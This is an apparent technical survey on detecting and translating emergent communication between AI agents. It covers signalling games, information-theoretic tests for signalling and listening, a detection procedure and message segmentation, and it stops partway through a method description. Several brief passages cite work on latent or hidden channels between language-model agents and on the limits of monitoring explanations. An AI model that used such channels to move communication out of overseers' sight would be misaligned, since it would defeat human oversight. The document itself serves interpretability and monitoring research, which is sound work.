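# Detecting and Translating Emergent Communication Between AI Agents

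## What emergent communication is and what an investigator can observe

In emergent communication, artificial agents exchange signals whose meanings nobody specified in advance. The agents start with a channel and a task, and the signals acquire meaning through training or repeated interaction. Researchers call the resulting code a protocol. It maps what a sender observes to the messages it produces, and those messages to what a receiver does. In *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, Boldt and Mortensen (2024) reserve the term "emergent communication" for cases where the designer leaves the content of the protocol open, and they exclude behaviour that simply results from training a model on human text. Later work has extended this research to language models, which start out with English but can still use it in ways nobody planned.

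The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 set out a game in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out from several. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau et al., 2024), a survey of 181 publications, dates the upsurge in research to 2016–2018, when attention turned to agents that learn by reinforcement, meaning from reward for success rather than from correct answers to copy. These agents often succeed at their tasks, but their messages are hard to interpret. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) compares interpreting them to linguistic fieldwork among aliens, because the investigator does not know where one "word" ends and the next begins, what the words refer to, or whether a symbol keeps its meaning across contexts.

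### From random signals to a shared code

The standard setting is the referential game. A sender observes a target object and sends a message. The receiver gets the message and a set of candidates, which includes the target and one or more distractors (wrong candidates). The receiver picks a candidate, and both agents earn a reward if it is the target. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) still uses this game, drawing a sender and receiver from a population for each round.

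The smallest version has two objects, a circle and a square, both always on display, and two signals, x and y. In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed a learning rule for this game that uses only urns of coloured balls. The sender has an urn for each object, starting with one x ball and one y ball. The receiver has an urn for each signal, starting with one "circle" ball and one "square" ball. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the object it must communicate and sends the signal on the ball. The receiver then draws at random from the urn for that signal and picks the object on the ball. Both players put their balls back after each round, and if they won, each adds another ball of the same kind.

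The first round has a 50% chance of success. Suppose the square comes up, the sender draws x, and the receiver draws "square". The sender's square urn now holds two x balls and one y, and the receiver's x urn holds two "square" balls and one "circle". The next time the square comes up, they win with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, about 61%. For the circle, the probability has dropped to 5/12, because the receiver is now more likely to answer "square" when it sees x. But a win for the circle is now more likely with y (1/4) than with x (1/6), so the next ball added to the circle urn will probably be a y, which would strengthen the link between y and the circle just as the first win linked x to the square.

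Argiento and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the division completes and the success rate tends to 100%. The pair is equally likely to settle on either of the two possible codes. Using y for circles is arbitrary, so a second training run from another seed (random starting point) may well end in the opposite code.

Agents succeed less reliably in larger games. Barrett (2006), in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran the same rule with equal numbers of states and signals, for a million plays per run. With three states, 9.6% of runs finished below 80% success; with four, 21.9% did, and with eight, 59.4%. In the failed three-state runs, two signals stood for one state and the third signal covered the other two. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that the expected payoff still rises in games of any size, but that synonyms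 (several signals for one state) and bottlenecks (one signal for several states) can persist. An investigator therefore cannot assume that signals and states match one-to-one, even when the agents communicate quite well.

Neural networks learn by the same principle, with adjustable weights in place of the urns. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives the update rules for one version. The sender's weights move in the direction R × ∇ log p(m|x), where x is the target, m is the message, and R is 1 if the receiver picked correctly and 0 otherwise. A message that led to a correct pick becomes more probable for that target. The receiver's rule has the same form, with its pick in place of the message, and both rules include an extra term that keeps the agents exploring.

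### Why the codes are hard to read

In that rule, R depends only on whether the pick was right, not on whether a human could understand the message, and the results reflect this. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained networks on pairs of photographs covering 463 kinds of object. The sender saw both pictures, knew which was the target, and could send one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. After 50,000 training games, every pair of agents succeeded 99–100% of the time. Yet one of the two sender designs used only two symbols, whatever the vocabulary size. Two are enough because the receiver only has to choose between two pictures.

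Lazaridou and colleagues interpreted the two symbols as a noisy split between living and non-living things. A later replication by Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni casts doubt on such readings. They trained agents on the same photographs, then tested them on blobs of random noise, and the agents did nearly as well. Lazaridou and Baroni infer that the agents probably used the signals to compare shallow visual properties of the two images. They conclude more generally that agents will develop a code sufficient for the task, and that hoping for more is wishful thinking.

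Agents' messages can become more legible if training includes some pressure toward legibility besides the reward for success. Lazaridou and colleagues improved legibility slightly by showing the sender and the receiver different pictures of the same kind of thing, such as a Chihuahua and a Boston terrier, so that the agents could no longer rely on pixel-level details. Ren and colleagues periodically replaced their agents with untrained ones that had to learn from their predecessors' messages, and the structure of the messages came to match that of the objects more closely. Agents trained without this procedure also played almost perfectly, but their language was the least structured of those compared.

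### Two languages for four objects

A pair of miniature languages makes the difference concrete. Each has four two-symbol messages for four objects.

| Object | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | 13 | 13 |
| red square | 14 | 24 |
| blue circle | 23 | 23 |
| blue square | 24 | 14 |

A and B both identify every object. In A, each symbol stands for one attribute: 1 is red, 2 is blue, 3 is circle and 4 is square. In B, the second symbol still gives the shape, but the colour depends on both symbols: 1 means red before a 3 and blue before a 4.

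In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) call a language naïvely compositional if each symbol refers to one element of the input regardless of the symbols around it. A meets this definition, but B does not. They also built a language that is more thoroughly "entangled" than B. Its two symbols encode the sum and the difference of two attribute values, so a reader needs both symbols to recover either attribute.

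Two quantities from information theory describe the contrast exactly. Entropy measures uncertainty, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. For four equally likely objects:

H(object) = −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits.

Mutual information is the amount of that uncertainty which a second variable removes, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. A message in either language settles the object, so:

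I(object; message) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

(Natural logarithms give the same quantities in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.) The two languages score the same on this measure. But the same calculation for only colour and the first symbol gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit in A and 1 − 1 = 0 bits in B, because in B a first symbol of 1 goes with red and blue objects equally often. The full message in B still carries the colour, but an investigator who tabulates symbols one at a time will not find it.

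Success at the game cannot favour A over B. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a result that rules this out, using a pair of networks in which one writes an English description of a language model's internal activations and the other rebuilds the activations from the description. If a consistent one-to-one rule rewrites every description and the second network undoes the rule before reading, the score stays exactly the same. The same argument applies to the referential game, where swapping messages 14 and 24 for both sender and receiver turns A into B without losing any rounds. Training may still not reach every convention equally often, since some may be easier for a network to learn than others.

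Where the learner has no such leanings, codes like B are more common. Barrett also simulated four states with two senders, each limited to two symbols, so that the receiver had to combine them. That game has 24 perfect codes. If the states are labelled as the four objects above, each symbol names a single attribute in 8 of the codes, while in the other 16, one symbol can be read only with the help of the other. Barrett's states have no colours or shapes that could bias the rule, so by symmetry two-thirds of the successful runs should end in one of those 16 codes.

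### What carries the messages

The agents described so far exchange discrete symbols, which an investigator can count. Other agents exchange real-valued vectors. This makes training easier because error signals can pass back through the channel from receiver to sender, but Lazaridou and Baroni point out that it effectively turns the two agents into one large network, in which each has access to the other's internal states. The investigator also has no list of symbols to start from.

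A third possibility is harder to notice because the signals are familiar. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe trained agents that treated the hint "red" or "yellow" as a strong cue to play the newest card. The hint had a private meaning in addition to its ordinary one. Free text offers far more room for such private meanings, and *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts models to use task-specific variants of language to test, among other things, how hard they are for outsiders to interpret.

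Language models can also send each other latent messages, which are vectors of internal activations, instead of text. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews eighteen such methods. Some send embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), some send hidden states (the output of a layer), and others send the key-value cache (the stored attention data that lets a model reuse earlier context). A single text token carries at most about 15–17 bits, while Liu puts the raw capacity of one hidden state above 40,000 bits.

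A latent channel doesn't necessarily carry as much information as it could, though. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) reports that latent messages beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair in one setting. But *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which latent messages never did better than text, and an audit which found that agents can appear to communicate while the latent channel carries little information. According to the same paper, deployed systems of this kind still exchange text.

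### What the investigator has to work with

How much an investigator can find out depends on the available evidence. Someone with only a log of messages cannot tell language A from language B, because both consist of the same four strings, and if the objects come up equally often, the strings have the same frequencies too. The investigator can still search the log for recurring pieces and estimate complexity, and can even translate messages given some outside knowledge. For instance, if blue squares were known to be the rarest object, the rarest message would presumably mean "blue square". Knowledge borrowed from human languages is a risky substitute. People give frequent things short names, but Lazaridou and Baroni report an experiment in which agents gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages.

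Messages paired with the situations that prompted them are much better evidence. One example of each object is enough to distinguish A from B. With enough pairs, an investigator can calculate mutual information, compile a dictionary, and measure how closely the structure of messages matches the structure of what they describe. These records cover only the sender's half of the protocol, so they can establish positive signalling (messages depend on what the sender observes or does) but not positive listening (messages change what the receiver does).

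Querying the agents helps with that. If an investigator sends the receiver 14 instead of 13, with all four objects on display, a receiver trained on A switches from the red circle to the red square, while one trained on B switches to the blue square. An investigator can also use queries to test situations that no log contains, as in the test with random noise.

An investigator with access to the agents' internals can also use methods such as probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's activations. Probes can detect information that never reaches the message. Denamganaï tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a language model's answer. A probe detected the hint's role from the activations, but that role did not appear in the written explanations of those activations. Latent messages require at least this level of access because the message is itself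 part of the sender's internal state.

Adding evidence never reduces how much an investigator could learn in principle. If one record can be computed from another, it cannot hold more information about anything than the other does, a result known as the data-processing inequality. But Denamganaï cautions that a reader with limited computing power may still find a fact easier to use in the smaller record.

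### Four goals

Detecting communication means establishing that messages carry information and that the receiver acts on them. It requires no idea of what they mean.

Describing the form of a language goes further, covering its units, how they combine, and how complex the whole is. A and B differ in form. But an investigator who sees the objects only as numbers could show that B's second symbol works alone and its first does not, without knowing that the numbers stand for shape and colour.

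Translation supplies those words. In one experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the message for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where 5261 meant food, 2250 meant baked food and 5211 meant pizza itself. But a translation can be accurate and still leave out what the sender meant to convey, as "red" would for the Hanabi hint.

Understanding the agents means knowing how they use their signals, and why, well enough to predict what they will do beyond the recorded cases. A good dictionary of the signals may not be enough for this. In another experiment from the same survey, two agents had to decide which of two tools suited a given fruit, and the same agent used different codes for the same meanings depending on whether it was describing the fruit or the tools. In the photograph game, a dictionary that matched symbols to kinds of object would have fitted the photographs better than chance, but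 it would not have led anyone to expect that agents trained on dogs and cars could still play with noise in place of photographs.

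## Testing whether the agents are communicating at all

In a referential game, a pair of agents that succeeds well above chance must be communicating somehow, because the receiver has no other way to know which candidate is the target. In most other tasks, success doesn't prove communication. Agents that move around, gather food or bargain can earn more reward by acting better on what they see themselves, even if the messages they send are regular but have no effect.

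Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) found such a case in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. The standard tests also come from this paper, which adapted some of them from earlier work.

### Signalling and listening

The distinction between positive signalling (messages depend on what the sender observes or does) and positive listening (messages change what the receiver does) comes from Lowe and colleagues. To put listening in symbols, let π(o, m) be the receiver's policy: the probabilities it gives to its possible actions when it observes o and gets message m. The receiver listens if, for some message m,

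‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0,

where 0 is a vector of zeros in place of the message, and the bars measure the distance between the resulting courses of behaviour. Lowe and colleagues concede that these definitions are very loose. Most agents with a channel will meet them to some degree, so the useful question is how strongly they do.

The comparison with zeros makes the definition of listening even looser. A receiver that picks the red circle whenever any message arrives and the blue square when it gets zeros meets the definition, even though it would treat all four messages of language A alike. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) fixes this with a definition in which a receiver listens with sensitivity s if at least s other messages would have led it to a different action. With all four objects on display, a receiver trained on A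 has a sensitivity of 3, since each of the other three messages changes its pick. If it looked only at the second symbol, its sensitivity would be 2.

Cope and Schoots also define signalling more precisely. Let V be everything the sender has seen and done so far, and W some part of it. The message m signals W if P(m | V) ≠ P(m | V without W), that is, if W helps predict the message for someone who already knows the rest of V. An investigator can use this definition to investigate which past event a message is about.

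### Speaker consistency and context independence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced speaker consistency, a score between 0 and 1 for how reliably a sender pairs a particular symbol with a particular action. Lowe and colleagues use a version without the rescaling, which is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

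SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ].

The investigator calculates p(a, m) by counting how often each message occurs with each action and dividing by the number of episodes. With natural logarithms and two equally common actions, the score ranges from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

A high score means that the message helps an onlooker predict the sender's next action, but the receiver may still ignore it. A low score is only weak evidence that the agents aren't communicating, because the sender may be reporting what it saw or did earlier rather than what it will do next. If the sender always takes the same action, the score is 0 whatever its messages contain. Chance also raises the score slightly in any finite sample. In the experiment described below, purely random messages scored between 0.001 and 0.016.

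Context independence, which Lowe and colleagues take from work by Ben Bogin and colleagues, compares messages with concepts such as colours or shapes. For each concept c, the investigator finds the message mᶜ that points to it most strongly, meaning the m with the highest p(c | m), and then calculates

CI = (1/|C|) Σ_c p(mᶜ | c) × p(c | mᶜ),

where |C| is the number of concepts. The first factor is high if the sender uses that message whenever the concept applies, and the second if it uses the message for nothing else.

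The calculation also works for single symbols. In language A, symbol 1 appears in every message about a red object and in no others, so red contributes 1 × 1 = 1. Blue, circle and square also contribute 1 each, so CI is 1. In language B, circle and square still contribute 1 each. But every symbol that appears with red appears equally often with blue, and it appears in only half of the messages about red objects. Red therefore contributes ½ × ½ = ¼, as does blue, and CI is (¼ + ¼ + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.625. Both languages identify every object, so B scores lower because of its form, not because it carries less information. Synonyms also lower CI. If a sender alternates between two words for red, each word appears in only half of the messages about red objects, which halves red's contribution. A high CI is therefore good evidence of signalling, but agents with a low CI may still be communicating.

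Some researchers also report the entropy of the messages a sender produces for a given input, and treat low entropy as a sign that the sender uses messages consistently. But an agent that sends the same message in every situation has the lowest possible entropy, so Lowe and colleagues doubt that this measure is very useful as a test.

### Instantaneous coordination

When Lowe and colleagues surveyed the field, instantaneous coordination was the only measure in use that was designed to detect listening. Also from Jaques and colleagues, it uses the same formula as speaker consistency but pairs one agent's message with the *other* agent's next action. It works well when a message always calls for the same response, but can fail completely when the right response depends on the situation.

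Suppose the receiver chooses between actions 1 and 2. In half of the rounds the best reply to x is 1 and the best reply to y is 2; in the other half the replies are the other way round. The receiver sees which kind of round it is in and always gives the best reply. Over all rounds, each of the four pairs of message and action occurs a quarter of the time, so

IC = 4 × ¼ × log [ ¼ / (½ × ½) ] = 0.

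The score can be zero even when every message changes the receiver's action. Lowe and colleagues give an example with randomly drawn payoffs. The photograph game has the same problem if an investigator records the receiver's action as "left" or "right". The receiver gets the two pictures in random order, so it picks each side half the time after any given symbol, even if it never makes a mistake.

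Lowe and colleagues count a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening, which seems too generous. Suppose both agents can see a traffic light. If the sender sends x at red and the receiver stops at red because of the light, the score will be high even though the receiver has ignored the message.

### Causal influence of communication

To get round both problems, the investigator can change the message and keep everything else as it was. Jaques and colleagues used this idea to reward agents for influencing each other. Lowe and colleagues turned it into a test, the causal influence of communication (CIC). For one situation s, the investigator gives the receiver each possible message in turn, reads off its action probabilities π(a | s, m), and calculates

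CIC(s) = Σₘ Σₐ p(m) π(a | s, m) log [ π(a | s, m) / p(a | s) ],

where p(a | s) = Σₘ p(m) π(a | s, m) is the receiver's average behaviour over all the messages. The result is again a mutual information, but it applies to a single situation, and the investigator averages over situations only afterwards. In the example where instantaneous coordination was 0, CIC is ln 2 in both kinds of round, the highest value possible with two actions.

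CIC depends heavily on the weights p(m), which the algorithm that Lowe and colleagues published takes from the sender's own policy in that situation. A well-trained sender of language A always sends 13 for a red circle, so p(13) is 1, the alternatives have no weight, and CIC is 0 even if the receiver follows every message exactly. With equal weights on the four messages, the same receiver scores ln 4 = 1.386 nats. An investigator testing whether the receiver listens should therefore give the alternatives substantial weight, preferably using messages that the sender sends in other situations.

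Causal influence of communication (CIC) can be high even when the message carries no information about the sender. For example, two agents could coordinate by reacting to a random symbol, as people do with a coin toss.

### Signals that changed almost nothing

Lowe and colleagues tried these measures on matrix games, in which two agents each choose an action and a table gives both their payoffs. The tables were 2×2, 4×4 or 8×8. Before acting, the agents took turns sending each other one symbol from a set of 4, 6 or 10. Each could see both agents' payoffs. Their interests only partly overlapped, and each agent learned from its own reward.

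When the payoff table was the same in every round, no communication developed. The agents mostly settled on fixed actions, so they had nothing worth announcing. The researchers then drew new random payoffs for each round to make the other agent's next move harder to guess. With this change, the messages seemed to announce moves. In the 2×2 games, speaker consistency rose to about 0.2, and context independence was 0.408, compared with 0.137 for random messages.

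The decisive check was to scramble the messages. Each agent still chose a symbol, but throughout training the other agent received a random one instead, so the chosen symbol had no effect. One further version left the layer that produces messages untrained, and another gave each agent entirely separate networks for its messages and its actions. In every version, speaker consistency was calculated from the symbols the agents chose to send, with the following results.

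| Training condition | 2×2 games | 4×4 games | 8×8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message layer left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The link between messages and actions came from the design of the networks. It cannot have arisen because it was useful, since scrambling the messages made no real difference. In the normal version, one set of layers processes the payoffs and feeds two output layers, one for the action and one for the message. To produce good actions, the shared layers have to separate games where action 1 is the better choice from games where action 2 is. The message layer receives the same separated inputs. Even if its weights are random, it will tend to assign different symbols to inputs that lie far apart, so the symbols line up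 with the actions. Using separate networks for actions and messages removes the shared layers. Lowe and colleagues write that the effect then disappears completely, which is a slight overstatement, since the score of 0.124 in the 4×4 games is still well above the 0.008 for random messages.

The CIC figures confirm that the receivers took little notice of the messages, but the published values appear to include an offset. The formula as printed has a minimum of 0, yet the lowest values in the three sizes of game were 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are ln 4, ln 6 and ln 10, the logarithms of the number of available messages, so the published figures must start from those floors. In the 2×2 games, 1.386 is therefore the score of a receiver that ignores every message, whereas on the printed formula with equal weights it was the score of a perfect receiver of language A. The average in the 2×2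 games was 1.408, which is 0.022 above the floor. The excess was 0.005 in the 4×4 games and not measurable in the 8×8 games. If the offset is simply additive, 0.022 is about 3% of the most that a receiver with two actions could reach. In 89.3% of the 2×2 games the figure was within 2% of the floor, although in the rest the message did shift the receiver's probabilities somewhat.

To find out why an agent would ignore a reliable announcement of its partner's next move, Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict that move with and without the message as an input. Leaving the message out barely reduced their accuracy, because the payoff tables already contained the information.

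Inspecting the weights in the receivers' networks would not have revealed that the agents were ignoring messages. An agent cannot listen if all the weights leading from its message input are zero, but in these agents they were about as large as the weights leading from the payoffs. The false signal also appeared when the agents had a different training algorithm and a memory of the last five rounds. Speaker consistency in the 2×2 games was then 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. Lowe and colleagues do not claim that this failure is common, but it could occur well beyond matrix games because agents often share layers between their actions and their messages.

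### Adding, scrambling and removing the channel

Higher reward is still good evidence of communication. If agents trained with a channel earn more than agents trained from scratch without one, the channel is probably carrying something they use. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the channel also adds capacity to the networks, which might help the agents learn even if they never exchange information. Training with scrambled messages controls for this, because the scrambled agents have the same networks and receive the same kind of input. In the matrix games, this comparison correctly showed no meaningful benefit from real messages. Agents earned 1.43 per round with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones in the 2×2 games, and 1.12 and 1.13 in the 8×8 games.

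Equal reward with and without a channel does not rule out communication, though. Agents trained without one may do just as well by convention, as drivers do by all keeping to the same side of the road. A receiver may also use a message to get information it could have worked out alone, in which case a pair trained without the channel will learn to do that and earn the same reward.

Averages over many training runs can hide communication too. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called Treasure Hunt, in which one agent can find the treasure but never reach it, while the other can reach it but sees only its immediate surroundings. In 50 runs without a channel, the final reward never exceeded 13. With a channel, 28% of runs exceeded 13, but the average over all 50 was only 12.45 because most pairs had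 never started to communicate. While the sender's symbols are random, the receiver does best to ignore them, which gives the sender no reason to improve them. Eccles and colleagues raised the share of runs above 13 to 94% by also training the agents directly for signalling and listening. After such training, high scores on measures of signalling and listening are weaker evidence of communication than usual, because the agents were trained to achieve them.

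More recent work still uses reward in this way. Hu and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure listening by how much reward rises when the channel is on. They also use "speaker consistency" to mean the cosine similarity of messages (how closely two vectors point in the same direction), so their figures can't be compared with the ones above.

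Switching off the channel of trained agents is quicker than training new agents, but the result can mislead. Neural networks often behave erratically on inputs unlike those they trained on. If a receiver has always had a symbol in its input, a row of zeros may disrupt its behaviour and lower the reward, even if it never got any information from the symbols. The drop in reward can then be mistaken for evidence of communication.

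A safer replacement is a real message from another episode. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, ran such a test on a task designed for the purpose. Accuracy was 0.999 with the true symbols, 0.503 with shuffled ones and 0.500 with none. Shuffled messages were no better than silence, so the benefit came entirely from the content. Researchers now test language models in a similar way. For example, *Draft-KV* (2026) compares matched, mismatched and absent messages.

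The method of shuffling affects the size of the drop. A receiver trained on language A will pick the right object 25% of the time, which is chance, if it gets one of the four messages at random, but it will never do so if the replacement is always wrong. Scores below chance are therefore a sign that the receiver follows the messages closely. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise found that wrong content was substantially worse than silence.

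None of these tests covers signals outside the channel. Lazaridou and Baroni mention agents that exchanged information through the number of turns they took before ending the game, regardless of which symbols they sent. Jaques and colleagues observed an agent that moved only when there were apples to collect. A partner that could not see the apples used the agent's movements as a signal. Scrambling the symbols would not disrupt either signal.

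### Delayed effects, confounding and cost

One-step CIC measures a message's effect only on the receiver's next action. In *Emergent Communication with World Models*, Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020) object that people seldom change what they are doing the moment they learn something. A receiver may act on a message many steps later, or understand it and rightly do nothing.

Eccles and colleagues extend CIC to cover a whole history of messages. They compare the receiver's action probabilities, given everything it has seen and been sent, with an estimate of what those probabilities would be without the messages. They also ran a more direct test on a typical successful run of Treasure Hunt, in which one symbol meant that the treasure was in the rightmost of four tunnels about 75% of the time. From step 100 onwards, they replaced all the finder's messages with that symbol and timed how long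 the other agent took to get near the end of that tunnel. The average fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1. In the run with the highest reward, which had a more complicated code, the same test cut the time from 85.4 steps to 41.3. These results show that the receiver went where the symbol indicated, an effect that took far too many steps for a one-step test to capture. They don't show that the agents found treasure faster, since the treasure was often elsewhere.

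Confounding occurs when something else affects both the message and the receiver's action. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measured listening by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it received. High accuracy could mean that the agent follows the messages, but it could also mean that sender and receiver are chasing the same prey. Their design also leaks information about what the receiver itself saw into the combined message, because each agent combines its incoming messages using weights that depend on its own observation.

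Changing the message by hand breaks such links, as long as nothing else changes. Jaques and colleagues stress that the investigator must hold fixed what the receiver currently sees and its memory state. Otherwise, the investigator can mistake an effect of earlier events for an effect of the current message.

Testing every message soon becomes impractical. With five symbols, as in Treasure Hunt, one step needs only five trials, but ten steps allow 5¹⁰ sequences, or nearly ten million. Some of the agents Li and colleagues trained could choose among 2³² messages, about four billion, in a single step. Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a small sample of messages drawn from the sender's policy, over a limited period, and only on agents near the sender.

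Test results can depend on which time steps an investigator chooses, as well as which messages. Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high in those steps but hard to see over the whole game. If messages matter in a tenth of all steps, an investigator who tests 20 steps at random has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of testing none of the steps where they matter.

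### A procedure for detection

These results suggest the following order of work, with cheap tests first.

1. List every route by which one agent could inform another, including movements and the number of turns. Record observations, memory states, messages and actions, and keep each training run separate.
2. Test for signalling. Calculate the mutual information between messages and the sender's observations and actions, past ones included, then shuffle the messages between episodes and calculate it again. Only the excess over the shuffled value counts.
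3. Look at the receiver's weights on the message input. If they are all zero, it cannot be listening through that channel, and the remaining steps are unnecessary.
4. Test for listening. Hold the receiver's view and memory fixed, substitute messages that the same sender used in other situations, and calculate CIC. Report the excess over its floor, and show how it varies from moment to moment as well as the average. As a check on the set-up, Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, put the original message back in as its own replacement, which must produce an effect of exactly zero.
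5. If the immediate effect is small, override the channel for a longer period with one message whose meaning seems clear, and see whether the receiver eventually does what that meaning predicts.
6. Train new agents from scratch with real messages, with scrambled messages and with no channel, using several seeds for each, and compare their rewards.
7. Read the results together. Signalling without listening suggests a by-product of the network, as in the matrix games. Listening without signalling means that the receiver is reacting to noise. If the agents do both but earn no more than agents with scrambled messages, they are communicating, though probably about something they could manage without.

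## Splitting messages into meaningful units

Once an investigator knows that agents are communicating, they must find the pieces of the messages that carry meaning. In language A every symbol is such a piece, but real agents often need longer ones. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2026) gave agents only 8 symbols to describe objects that had 42 possible values on one attribute. The agents therefore had to combine symbols, as English builds "apple" from letters that have nothing to do with fruit.

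Agents may do the same when they have more symbols than they need. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, analysed agents that had 32 symbols for 16 attribute values. In their analysis, a lone 7 went with one value, while the sequence 7 7 went with a combination of two others. An investigator who treated each symbol as a word would have read 7 7 as the first value stated twice.

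A morpheme is the smallest piece of a message that has a meaning. To find morphemes, an investigator has to work out where each piece begins and ends and what it means. The oldest method tries only to find the boundaries.

### Cutting where the next symbol is hard to predict

In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris proposed a way to find the boundaries between morphemes in a stream of speech without knowing what any of them mean. *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* illustrates it with the sentence "he's quicker". For each opening stretch of the sentence, Harris counted how many different sounds could come next. If the count jumps from 14 to 29 at the end of "he" and does not rise again with the next sound, his method places a boundary after "he". Ueda (2023), in *On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages*, gives a similar example with letters.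 After "natura" the next letter must be "l", but after "natural" the next letter is hard to guess, which suggests that a word has ended.

The modern version, Harris's articulation scheme, replaces the count with branching entropy, the uncertainty about the next symbol x after a particular stretch s:

h(s) = −Σₓ P(x | s) log₂ P(x | s).

A program starts at each position in a message, extends a substring one symbol at a time, and marks a boundary wherever h rises by more than a chosen threshold.

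Suppose the agents spelled out the symbols of language A, with "ba" for 1, "de" for 2, "fo" for 3 and "gu" for 4. A red circle is then "bafo" and a red square "bagu". After "b" the next letter is always "a", so h(b) = 0. After "ba" it is "f" or "g" equally often, so h(ba) = 1 bit, and the program correctly cuts "bafo" into "ba" and "fo". But the spelled-out strings are the same in language B, so the program makes the same cuts there, even though "ba" has no meaning of its own in that language.

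In *創発言語でも Harrisの分節原理は成り立つのか？* (the title asks whether Harris's principle also holds in emergent languages), Ueda, Ishii and Miyao (2022) tested the scheme on agents that described 4,096 objects in messages of 32 symbols, drawn from an alphabet of 8. The receiver had to reconstruct the object rather than pick it out. The objects ranged from having a single attribute with 4,096 values in some runs to 12 attributes with two values each in others. Of 24 training runs, 23 produced a language that worked for at least 99% of objects. In these languages, as in human ones, the next symbol became easier to predict on average as the stretch of preceding symbols grew longer, but harder at particular points, which gave the program boundaries to mark.

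The researchers reasoned that if the segments were words for attributes, messages about objects with more attributes should contain more segments. The number of boundaries did not rise steadily with the number of attributes at any of the nine thresholds they tried. If anything, it was highest for objects with only one attribute.

*On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme* (2023), by the same three researchers, adds two tests. If the segments are meaningful, the number of distinct segments should grow when each attribute has more values. Topographic similarity (TopSim), the correlation between distances among inputs and distances among messages, should also be higher when messages are compared by segment rather than by single symbol. The languages failed all three tests, and Ueda concludes that the segments are probably not meaningful. The tests are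 indirect because nobody has a correct segmentation to compare with.

Agents can come closer to Harris's scheme if training favours it. In *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, Ueda and Taniguchi (2023) gave the receiver a language model that predicted each next symbol, and added a penalty for messages to which this model gave a low probability. The resulting languages passed the first two tests. They still failed the third because, although the segments matched the objects better than before, the single symbols had improved even more. Ueda and Taniguchi suspect that the agents spelled the same segment in several ways. Their result suggests that Harris's scheme fails partly because the usual training objective does nothing to make symbols predictable. But an investigator studying agents that already have a language cannot change how they learned it.

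The scheme also finds units in random messages. Gilberti and colleagues ran it on artificial languages they had designed and calculated how much more closely the segments matched attributes than single symbols did. A ratio above 1 was supposed to show that the segments were meaningful. Languages with random messages averaged 3.4, compared with 4.9 for languages made by joining units end to end.

Units with gaps in them are also hard to segment. In "played", the past tense is a separate piece at the end, but in "sang" a vowel inside the root marks it. Arabic verbs work like "sang" far more often than Spanish ones do. Gilberti and colleagues tested Harris's scheme and a method borrowed from data compression on 50 small sets of verb forms from each language. The methods produced meaningful segments for up to 76% of the Spanish sets but at most 8% of the Arabic ones. Emergent languages can also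 have such units. In one, the letter "e" recurred throughout every message about objects with a certain attribute value, as in "eedhedhee" and "eehedebeb", so no single cut could separate those letters from the rest.

### Finding pieces and meanings together

Boldt and Mortensen's method, CSAR (Count, Select, Ablate, Repeat), uses the meanings of messages to decide how to split them into units. It needs a set of records, each pairing a message with a set of labels for what the message describes, such as {red, circle}.

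1. **Count.** List every unbroken run of symbols in the messages and every combination of labels in the records. Count how many records contain each run, each combination, and both together. One message of ten symbols contains up to 55 runs, and five labels make 31 combinations.
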